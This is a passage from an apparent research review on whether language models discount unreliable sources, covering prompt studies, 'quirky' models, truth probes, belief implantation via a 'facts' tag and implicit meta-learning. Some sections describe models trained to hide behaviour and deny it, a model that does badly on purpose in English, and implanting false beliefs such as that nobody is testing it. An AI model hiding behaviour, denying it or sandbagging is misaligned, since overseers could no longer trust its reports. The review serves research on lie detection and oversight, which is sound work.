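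The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition could reverse this ranking. When the prompt showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over a single table from a government agency. The repetition moved the probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points, although it added no evidence. When a single table was attributed to two social media users, the average change was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people supporting a claim. Telling them that repetition should not influence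 the answer helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

The sources a model says it finds credible are usually, but not always, the ones it favours when given conflicting tables. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated rankings with their behaviour in 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

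### Using a source the model can recognise as poor

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found a much wider gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a forum, fan fiction and other sources, and gave each document a web address. In the simplest task, a model received a question, one untrustworthy document that answered it, and 15 irrelevant documents. The instructions told it to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if it had no reliable information.

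Most models answered anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 repeated the figure from a piece of fan fiction 99.8% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still repeated the figure 71% of the time when the document was fan fiction and 37% of the time when it came from 4chan. All the models could identify the better sources when asked.

The models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. With an encyclopedia article and a 4chan post in the prompt, o3 failed to give the encyclopedia's answer only 1.3% of the time, while Llama 3.3, a Meta model that does not reason at length before answering, failed 18% of the time. When asked to write a summary using both documents, o3 included something from the 4chan post 41% of the time. The models evidently recognized the difference in quality, but used it more readily to choose between two answers than to reject the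 only answer available.

In one case Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and called for caution. It then drafted a summary with a vague mention of grants, and the final version named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the fan fiction. These models are more than a year old, so the failure rates may well be different today. The documents were also artificial enough that some models suspected the facts were made up.

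### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

Perhaps the models in these studies were unsure how much worse one source was than another. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) removed this uncertainty by stating the source's reliability as a number. They gave four models multiple-choice exam questions in English and four Indian languages. Each model first answered without help. It then saw the question again with an added sentence saying, for example, that "a source that is correct 20% of the time" chose a particular option. That option was always wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to it on questions the model had first answered correctly.

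| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated reliability and Qwen not at all. GPT-5.4 hardly responded either, but it seldom switched in any condition. Qwen abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers to follow a source that was usually wrong. However, a model that is unsure of its answer has good reason to switch when the source is right 90% of the time. The test didn't allow the models to reason before answering. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't measure how often a model would switch to the same wrong option without any source, so the smallest figures may be noise.

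Descriptions in words also had an effect. When the sentence said that a subject expert had chosen the wrong option, the four models switched in 41.1% of cases overall, compared with 12.5% when it said that most people had chosen it. Merely mentioning a majority had a fairly weak effect, as in the experiments with tables.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule

To judge whether a response is too strong or too weak, we need to know how far a stated reliability ought to move an answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, calculate this for questions with four options. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the option it names is right, the source had a probability r of naming it. If that option is wrong, the probability was (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the option's odds by the ratio of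 the two, so on a logarithmic scale the odds should move by

shift = log(3r / (1 − r))

The shift is zero at r = 25%, where the source is only guessing. It is negative below 25%, because a source that does worse than guessing is evidence against the option it names. If the stated reliability rises from 5% to 95%, the shift should rise by 5.89, which multiplies the odds by 361.

Guo and colleagues tested two small models with reasoning switched on, sampling 200 answers to each question at each stated reliability. The shift rose by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3 and 1.5 instead of 361. Both models also moved towards the named option when the source was described as right 25% of the time, and even when it was described as never right.

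When a professor said that an option was not the answer, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But when "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" suggested an option, its log-odds still rose by about 0.44 on average. A suggestion from the user's dog raised them by at least 2, about as much as one from a friend. The models seem to have responded mostly to the suggestion itself and only slightly to who made it.

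These results come from models with at most a few billion parameters, and the larger Gemma in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit was far more sensitive to stated reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four of the strongest models of 2026, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that they too followed a wrong suggestion more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a reference point, because in ordinary conversation nobody knows exactly how reliable a source is or how confident the model was beforehand.

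They also found that models that resist bad suggestions tend to resist good ones. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In two smaller open models, setting 1,000 weights to zero to reduce deference to users also made the models less responsive to experts and reference works, including when those sources were right. Models therefore use some of the same mechanisms to adopt claims from different sources in the prompt. A model that rarely repeats an unreliable claim may be slow to change its answers rather than better at judging sources.

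A prompt can also show a source's record instead of stating it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a log of 20 river forecasts by each of two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave a new river forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave the better forecaster more credence, by 18 to 30 points, on the natural causes of other events in the village, such as a fever. For claims that spirits were responsible, the difference was at most 6 points. The models rated such claims close to zero to begin with, which left little room for a difference. But when the prompt described a village where spirits exist, the forecaster's record still affected four of the five models' ratings less for spirit claims than for natural ones. The models could therefore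 infer reliability from examples, and most applied it to some new subjects.

### What prompts can't show about training

In all of these prompt experiments, the model had the source and the claim in its context when it answered, and its parameters did not change. The results therefore don't measure source-conditioned learning.

Recognising a poor source doesn't guarantee that a model will learn less from it. A model that identifies a page as fan fiction can use that to predict the next words better, but the training loss still rewards it for predicting the invented agency's budget. It may also be trained on the page early in pretraining, before it has learned anything about fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman add that documents on the same subject often don't appear together in pretraining, which makes contradictions hard to detect.

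TruthfulQA scores don't settle the matter either. Alpaca may have given many false answers because popular errors had become its general answers, which would be content learning. Or the wording of the questions may have cued it to answer like people who believe those errors, in which case it might answer correctly if the questions were worded differently.

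## Can a model confine wrong answers to one context and answer correctly in others?

A model can learn to answer wrongly when a prompt contains one name and correctly when it contains another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 "quirky" models to do this. They took eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each model on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training answer was right when the prompt named Alice and followed a false rule when it named Bob.

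Bob's rules imitate plausible human mistakes. For example, he counts a city as northern if it lies east of Greenwich, and a sum as correct if it is the true total with the first digit raised by one. These errors are coherent, but Bob's answers aren't always the opposite of the truth. Alice calls Tokyo northern because it is north of the equator, and Bob does too because it is east of Greenwich.

The table shows how well the models separated true statements from false ones on the hardest quarter of the questions. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both columns measure agreement with the truth, so a model that has learned Bob's errors should score low under his name.

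| Task | Bob's rule | Score under Alice | Score under Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | Look for words from a list of positive words | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for negation words | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether it lies east of Greenwich | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Is this subtraction right? | Raise the first digit of the true result by one | 0.90 | 0.37 |
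| Is this square right? | Raise the first digit of the true result by one | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Is this city the regional capital? | Pick the region's largest city | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Did this author write this book? | Check only the first name | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average, including other tasks | | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Mallen and colleagues took these scores from classifiers on the model's last layer rather than from its stated answers, but found the two similar in practice. The scores for subtraction and squaring fall well below 0.5 under Bob's name because many false statements in those tests matched his rule, and the models rated those statements above the true ones.

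The models did not learn to separate the two names on every task. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the errors about capitals and authors were hard to learn by fine-tuning. A region's largest city is often also its capital, so the score under Bob's name would stay high even if a model had learned his rule. The standard prompts always named one of the two characters, so the scores don't measure how the models would answer if the prompt named nobody.

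### Finding the right answer inside the model

Mallen and colleagues also tested whether a model still represents the right answer while it gives Bob's wrong one. They used probes, simple classifiers that each read the model's activations at one layer. They trained each probe on prompts that named Alice and then applied it to prompts that named Bob. A probe can succeed on the Alice prompts either by detecting the truth or by predicting the model's answer, because the two coincide there, but they often differ on the Bob prompts.

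Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. To express this as one number, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the two contexts a probe closed:

share recovered = (probe's score − score under Bob) / (score under Alice − score under Bob)

The best method, which compares the activations after appending each of the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name, and tested on the hardest quarter, with Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87.

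In later layers, the probes were less reliable and sometimes predicted the model's wrong output instead of the right answer. The right answer could still be decoded from the last layer, where a probe trained on the true answers with Bob's name in the prompt scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for prompts with Alice's name. But a probe trained only on prompts with Alice's name did not reliably predict it. Mallen and colleagues therefore picked the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. They measured this only on the kind of prompts the probe was trained on, so they did not need the right answers to Bob's questions to choose a layer.

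Joshi and colleagues found something similar in a small network, where they could read both the true and the false answer before the network gave either. The quirky models are much larger, but their fine-tuning also made it easy to retain the truth, because half of it consisted of right answers to the same kinds of question. A model trained only on Bob's answers might not retain the truth as well. Mallen and colleagues also doubt that a model could keep every person's opinions available in every context, since its activations have limited room.

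### More names and other cues

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), from the same research group, EleutherAI, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models learned to distinguish the two groups of names on some tasks but not on others. During training, both models often learned the right answers first and only later began to answer differently under the Bob-like names. Burns and colleagues saw a similar order when a large model learned from a small one's labels. Johnston and colleagues also found that, on some tasks, performance on held-out questions deteriorated before the model had learned to distinguish the two groups. This happened to Llama on science questions, hemispheres and authors, and to Mistral on modular addition and authors.

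Johnston and colleagues mainly wanted to test a warning system. Mallen and colleagues had fitted a detector to the activations from easy questions with Alice's name, and it distinguished hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that this detector partly just recognised the name Alice. When they tested detectors on names that were not in the data used to fit them, performance got worse or at best stayed the same on every task but one. With Llama, the detectors still worked well on arithmetic but did little better than guessing on most other tasks, including two where Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups. Recognising the name can't explain the recovered answers in the original experiment, though, because Bob's name in the prompt doesn't indicate whether a particular sum is right.

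A cue can also be a category of words. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of honest and dishonest answers, fine-tuned four open-weight models on true-or-false questions. The training answers were wrong when the prompt began with a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting, and right otherwise. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model could learn this by working out the right answer and reversing it, a shortcut that Bob's rules don't offer.

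### Do probes detect truth?

Later tests of probes have been less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) produced wrong answers by prompting rather than fine-tuning, telling three models to play characters such as a Ptolemaic astronomer, who denies that the Earth travels around the Sun. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as ordinary assistants and incorrectly in character, which left 8,916 responses. They then tested whether eight existing probes could separate the true responses from the false ones.

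Many probes failed, especially when von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false response after the same character description, so that the description no longer gave the answer away. Further tests suggested that the probes were often detecting something that usually accompanies truth. In one, the model had to put its answer to an addition problem in square brackets. The true answer was in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so a probe that detects obedience would favour the false answer. Another test used examples in the prompt to make false answers more likely than true ones. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, so a simple probe could still separate true answers from false ones in these models.

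The quirky models partly guard against one of these confusions, mistaking likelihood for truth. When the prompt contains Bob's name, the model is usually more likely to give the false answer, so a probe that measured only likelihood would have favored Bob's false answers. The middle-layer probes didn't, although some of the later-layer ones did.

A model that gives a false answer after fine-tuning may have come to treat it as true, or may only have learned to give that answer to that question. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The quirky models answer correctly under Alice's name, so they kept the knowledge in at least one context. But Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie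 only if the model knows the truth in the context where it makes the statement, and only the probes provide evidence that the quirky models do.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals what they are hiding. Two of them do badly on mathematics questions in English but perform normally in any other language, so the language of the question acts as the cue. When asked about their hidden behaviour, all 13 models denied it, and the researchers tested whether detectors could recognise these denials as lies. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's replies had been right 81 to 85% of the time when the original models lied because a prompt told them to. On the trained models they were right 50 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These detectors had to transfer from prompted lies to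 denials learned in training. Mallen and colleagues gave their probes an easier test, transferring from one name to another within a single model and task.

### A tag that contains the false claim

The quirky models learn the error in training, and the name in the prompt determines whether they give it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put the false claim itself in the prompt, inside a tag labelled "facts". They wanted a model that treats whatever is in the tag as its own knowledge. Training encourages this model to trust the tag every time, so the experiment can show that a belief depends on context, but not that the model has learned to distrust a source.

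Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that nobody is testing it, to see how it behaves. The usual method, synthetic document fine-tuning, needs a new training run for each set of claims. A model trained to believe anything inside a tag would need only one run.

Sutradhar and Roger had other models write about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, and news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated them as true. Each training example was a claim in the tag followed by a document about it. The training loss covered only the document, so the model learned to continue as if the claim were true rather than to repeat the tag. The main model, based on Qwen3-8B, trained on nearly half a million documents about 1,025 claims. Some of the claims were true, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

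They then put claims from outside the training data in the tag and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and they asked how old the company was. The model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, assumed that the current year was 2023, and answered 28 years.

Sutradhar and Roger count an answer towards the belief rate only if it acts on the claim and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. In a separate comparison, they report about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000 for answers that don't cite the prompt, so the rates of 0.65 and 0.86 may include some answers that cite it.

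Much of the difference between the models is in whether they cite the prompt. The original Qwen often went along with a claim in the tag but nearly always said where the claim came from. In a small experiment with 40 training claims, it acted on the tag in 30% of its answers and did so without citing the tag in 8%. After training on 100 documents per claim, these figures rose to 56% and 28%. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims after training on 1,000 or more, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. The 8B result may therefore not extend to larger models, which could be better at tracking where a claim came from.

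The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, so Sutradhar and Roger tested the model on 50 others from two public datasets, such as the claim that Kuching, a Malaysian city, is a province of Taiwan. The belief rate again rose with the number of training claims, but it started lower and reached about 0.6 after 4,000.

On questions that required several steps of reasoning from the claim, the tagged model did almost as well as models that had each trained on untagged documents about one claim. It did worse on practical tasks such as debugging code, where it cited the prompt more often. Claims about events after the model's original training ended were also harder to implant, even though nothing in that training contradicted them. According to Sutradhar and Roger, the model had no memory to attribute these claims to, so it attributed them to the prompt.

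To test whether the belief held up under challenge, a user questioned the model's answer and then insisted that authoritative references stated the opposite. The tagged model still asserted the false claim after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The models trained on one claim each held to it even more often.

### Looking for signs of disbelief

A model can act on a claim without treating it as true, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of the words that activations in the middle of a model favour, whether or not the model writes them. The lens uses a linear map to estimate how the activations at one layer will affect the last layer, then applies the model's usual step for turning its last layer into words.

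For each layer, Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten entries expressed falsehood or confusion, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. In one test, they counted these entries just after the model read the tag and averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
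| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained with tags | True | 0.010 |
| Trained with tags | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on one claim without a tag | The false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on one claim without a tag | A different false claim | 0.324 |

The original model's activations differed clearly between true and false claims. After training with tags, this difference almost disappeared, even for claims that were not in the training data. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so a mismatch between the old lens and the trained models probably doesn't explain the change.

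However, a low count doesn't prove that the model believes a claim. Training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34, so some of the change may reflect the model flagging falsehoods there less in general. Within the tagged model, the count also did not predict which claims the model would maintain when challenged.

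Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model citing the tag, and the results of this step are harder to interpret. They rewarded answers that acted on the claim and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, which is almost how they define the belief rate. The rate rose on most tests, and the share of claims that survived both challenges rose from 47% to 55%. But the model could have earned the reward just by learning not to mention the tag, and they acknowledge that this makes their evaluations harder to trust. In one early run, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing while its belief rate reached 1.0.

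They checked the activations again partly for this reason. After reinforcement learning, the count of falsity words stayed low, and claims with higher counts were less likely to survive a challenge. This makes the count a more credible measure of belief, although the same relationship did not hold before reinforcement learning.

### What happens without the tag

A belief that depends on the tag should disappear when the tag is removed. Training on tagged documents alone did not achieve this. With no tag in the prompt, the resulting model acted on false claims at a rate of 0.56, about as high as the 0.57 that the best version of this training reached with a tag. The comparison rate for models trained on a single claim without a tag was 0.10.

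Sutradhar and Roger dealt with this by adding ordinary questions, answered by the original model, that had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an unrelated claim. Even an ideal predictor would need this contrast. The size of the training steps also mattered. In an early comparison of three sizes, all produced the same level of belief with the tag, but only the smallest left the model's untagged answers unchanged.

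Training on so much false material might make a model worse at judging what exists, even if it repeats the planted claims only when the tag is present. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, with no tag in the prompt, and compared the probabilities of those two words. They paired 24 invented things with real ones of the same type, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The table shows the average probability of "real".

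| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Trained on one claim without a tag | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The last row is an average over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. They still rated real things as real, but gave invented ones about a one-in-three chance of being real. For well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, all the models' ratings stayed close to the original model's. The tagged model rated invented things as much less likely to be real than the 25 models did, although it had trained on about 50 times as many documents. The tag may have kept much of the false material from spreading, but the true claims and ordinary questions in that model's training data could also have helped. Sutradhar and Roger did not test their effects on this measure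 separately.

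## Do models learn less from a source that has been wrong before?

In the experiments with tags and names, the cue was in the prompt when the model answered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (ICML 2024) ran the first direct test of whether a source's past record also affects how much a model learns from that source's next text. Their model learned less from a source that had been wrong before, but it still learned some of the source's errors.

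They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it usually relies on an algorithm designed for the purpose, such as one that looks for parameters from which a little more training will generalise well. In this experiment, ordinary next-token training, which was not designed for meta-learning, changed how much the model learned from later texts.

### The two-tag experiment

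The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Six questions about each person covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers gave dates only to the nearest century or decade, because an exact birthday could identify someone like Alexander the Great without any definition.

Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. Because the tags were random strings, the model could not have learned in pretraining that one was more reliable than the other. The definitions and the questions were separate training texts, and the model never had a definition in its context when it predicted an answer.

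In stage one, the model might train on a definition with the reliable tag that states that xyz is Cleopatra. The questions and answers about xyz match this definition, describing a queen who lived in Egypt in the first century BC. Another definition, with the unreliable tag, states that abc is Socrates, but the questions and answers about abc describe a king who lived in the United Kingdom and died in the nineteenth century.

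The alias bgn does not appear in stage one, so after that stage the model can only guess what bgn did. "King" is a good guess because the data contains many royals. In stage two, the model trains on a definition of bgn as Darwin, with the reliable tag, but on no questions about bgn. If it internalises the definition, it will answer "scientist". Another new alias, qwe, is defined as Marie Curie, with the unreliable tag. This definition is also correct, because the test scores answers about qwe against the facts of Curie's life. A model that had learned to disregard the unreliable tag would still answer "king" when asked about qwe.

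The table shows all the groups of people in the experiment.

| Stage | Definition | Training questions per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable tag, right name | 5 | 1,000 |
| One | Unreliable tag, wrong name | 5 | 1,000 |
| One | None | 5 | 400 |
| One | None, and real names instead of aliases | 5 | 400 |
| Two | Reliable tag, right name | 0 | 320 |
| Two | Unreliable tag, right name | 0 | 320 |
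| Two | New tag, right name | 0 | 320 |
| Neither | None | 0 | 240 |

For people in stage one, the test used the sixth question, which the model had not seen, and for the others it used all six. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the whole experiment 20 times, each time with new tags and aliases and a new division of the people.

### Learning the source and the errors

After stage two, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about aliases with the unreliable one. The stage-two definitions were equally correct for both tags, and because the stage-two data contained no questions, the model could not reduce its training loss by treating the tags differently. The difference must therefore come from how reliable each tag was in stage one, which makes this an example of source-conditioned learning.

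The paper plots the accuracies instead of listing them, and calls the differences "small but significant". The ordinary questions may understate the effect, since a model can often guess a person's gender or occupation without knowing who the person is. So the researchers also asked for the name directly, with questions such as "What is the name of bgn?" The model answered fewer of these correctly, but the gap between the tags was larger.

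An ideal predictor would show a much larger gap. In stage one it would learn that definitions with the reliable tag always agree with the questions and that the others never do, so in stage two it would accept every definition with the reliable tag and reject the rest. Pythia could not match this even if it fully accepted definitions with the reliable tag, because it has not learned every fact about these people. But a small gap suggests that it only partly discounted the unreliable source.

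The results from stage one also suggest this. Definitions with the reliable tag improved the model's answers, compared with aliases that had questions but no definition. This is unsurprising, because knowing that xyz is Cleopatra helps to predict the training answers about xyz. Definitions with the unreliable tag made the answers slightly worse than having no definition, which would not have happened if the model had ignored them.

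In *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers conclude that a definition's usefulness for predicting other texts can't be the only reason a model internalises it. Treating abc as Socrates makes the training answers about abc harder to predict, yet the model still moved slightly towards doing so. In the later version, they suggest that the model associated the alias with the name because the two appeared next to each other.

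So the model learned which source to rely on, but the other source's claims still influenced it. However, the drop in accuracy was small, and the false definitions may have partly confused the model about abc without making it answer as if abc were Socrates. When asked for abc's name, the model never gave the name of the person the questions and answers described.

### A tag the model had not seen before

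The third tag in stage two was new to the model, so it had no record of reliability. The model did better on the naming questions when definitions had this tag than when they had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this.

On this test, the model learned less from a source with a good record than from one with no record, which complicates the idea that it learned to trust the reliable source. The comparison between the two familiar tags shows only that a bad record leads to less learning than a good one. Perhaps the model had already seen each familiar tag in 1,000 definitions, 20 times each, so an unfamiliar string at the start of a text made the definition less predictable and the resulting update larger. The paper doesn't test this.

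When the researchers instead combined the data from both stages in a single round of training, definitions with the reliable tag did better than those with the new tag. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was about as large as in the two-stage version. But it is harder to tell here whether the tags' records affected later learning, because the model learns the records and the new definitions at the same time.

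### Sources that are only sometimes right

Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. To imitate this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the definitions with each tag were right in stage one. A share α of the definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the questions, and the same share of those with the unreliable tag disagreed. At α = 0.95, for example, definitions with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time and those with the unreliable tag 5%.

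An ideal predictor would match its confidence in a new definition to the tag's record. For a new alias with no questions about it, the difference in confidence between the two tags would be

gap = α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1

This is zero at α = 0.5, 0.9 at α = 0.95 and 1 at α = 1. Likewise, the model did not distinguish between the tags at α = 0.5, and the gap between its results for them grew as α increased.

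At α = 0.5, the model still internalised stage-one definitions more when they agreed with the questions, so it did not need a source cue to favour a claim that the rest of the data supported.

At α = 0.95, the tag mattered more than this support. On a naming question, the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on five answers about each alias. These answers were always correct, so an ideal predictor would have relied on them and ignored the tag. A source's good record can therefore make a model absorb its occasional errors, even when other training texts contradict them.

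"Reliable" in this experiment means only that a source agrees with the other training texts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread misconceptions or conspiracy theories could make a bad source look reliable in the same way. If most of the training data repeated the forum's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, this kind of learning would favour the forum over the encyclopedia.

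### The position of the tag

The order of the words in a definition also mattered. On the naming questions, the model learned more from the reliable tag only when the name came last. This happened both with the order used in the main experiment (tag, alias, name) and with a second order (alias, tag, name).

When the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on the naming questions. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on a statement in one direction often can't reverse it. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" that did not predict his name when given "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The tests here start from the alias and ask about the person, so a model trained on a definition that starts from the person learns the association in the wrong direction.

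This doesn't explain the results for the order alias, name, tag, where the association is in the right direction. There, the tag's effect disappeared on the naming questions, though a weaker effect remained on the ordinary ones. A likely reason is that Pythia predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a tag that comes after the name can't affect how the model predicts the name or the resulting parameter update. By the same reasoning, a correction printed underneath a false claim would come too late to change what the model learns from predicting the claim itself.

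### Other models and kinds of data

In the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom before it can detect that a definition is wrong. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models.

The evidence is weaker for T5, an older type of model with separate networks for reading input and writing output, although the main text describes it as a successful replication. According to the appendix, accuracy fell during single-stage training, which makes that result hard to interpret, and two-stage training on questions about films, books and other creative works showed no effect. Pythia did show the effect on these questions, which covered about 6,900 works, but on the ordinary questions the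 effect seems to have been smaller than for famous people.

A model can learn this way without pretraining. The researchers trained a much smaller network from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99. Each definition matched an alias to its number, and each question was whether that number was in a list of eight. The network learned slightly more from new definitions with the reliable tag, a difference that was statistically very clear over 50 runs.

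When the researchers gave this network more training questions per alias, it answered 99% of new questions correctly, but the definitions no longer made any difference in either stage. The network could apparently work out each number from the questions alone, so it would have gained little from using the definitions or learning which tag to rely on.

They also reproduced the effect in an image classifier. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and the tag was a row of black and white squares above the grid. A definition showed the labels for all nine digits at once, while a question highlighted one digit and asked for its label. The tag made a difference with at least 50 aliases, and the difference grew as the number of aliases increased. The effect therefore isn't specific to language, although the classifier was trained on everything in one stage, so this experiment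 has the same weakness as the single-stage experiment on text.

### Do the updates point in the same direction?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not have a conclusive explanation, but their best-supported hypothesis concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text contains one number for each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. If the gradients of two texts point in similar directions, training on one also lowers the loss on the other.

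Suppose the model takes one small step of size η to reduce the loss on a definition. With the simplest training algorithm, the loss on a question about the same alias changes by approximately

change in question loss ≈ −η × |∇D| × |∇Q| × cos θ

Here |∇D| and |∇Q| are the lengths of the two gradients and θ is the angle between them. If cos θ is positive, training on the definition makes the right answer more probable. If cos θ is zero, the model can learn to predict the definition perfectly without getting better at answering the question.

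The hypothesis is that stage one brings the gradients of reliable-tag definitions closer to the gradients of their questions, and that this carries over to new aliases with the same tag. To check this, the researchers took models that had trained only on stage-one data and calculated the gradients for the stage-two definitions and questions. They averaged the similarity as follows:

average alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Dᵢ, ∇Qᵢⱼ)

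There are n definitions with k questions each, and ρ is the similarity measure, which was cosine similarity in the main test. Before the model had trained on any of these definitions, the average similarity was higher for the reliable tag.

A different measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference between the tags, or possibly a difference in the opposite direction. This is probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer, and two long gradients can be further apart than two short ones even when they point in nearly the same direction.

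The measurement clarifies what happens in stage two, but it comes close to restating the result. If a training step on a definition with the reliable tag reduces the loss on the matching questions more than a step on one without it, the model will answer those questions better afterwards. It is harder to explain why stage one leaves the gradients like this.

One possible explanation is a side effect of training on small batches of texts. Smith and colleagues showed in 2021 that such training favours parameters for which the gradients of different batches are similar, and that this tendency weakens as the batches get larger. To test this explanation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the batch size in single-stage training. The effect of the tags weakened with larger batches and practically disappeared when one batch contained nearly all the data. But the models' accuracy also fell on every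 group of aliases, so larger batches may have weakened the effect simply by making the models learn less overall. In a smaller Pythia model, the trend may also have reversed at the smallest batch size.

### Does the model look up the tag when it answers?

Under the selective retrieval hypothesis, the difference arises when the model answers. In stage one, the model might store both kinds of definition in its parameters but learn to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. It would then store both kinds in stage two as well, but not use those with the unreliable tag when answering.

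If so, the model's activations during a question about an alias should contain information about the tag in that alias's definition. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the tag from the activations. With the standard order of tag, alias, name, the probes did no better than chance, and they couldn't even detect whether the alias had been defined. The effect clearly occurs with this order, so the model probably doesn't work by retrieving the tag and then using or ignoring the definition accordingly. In a July 2024 summary of the work, the first author calls the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

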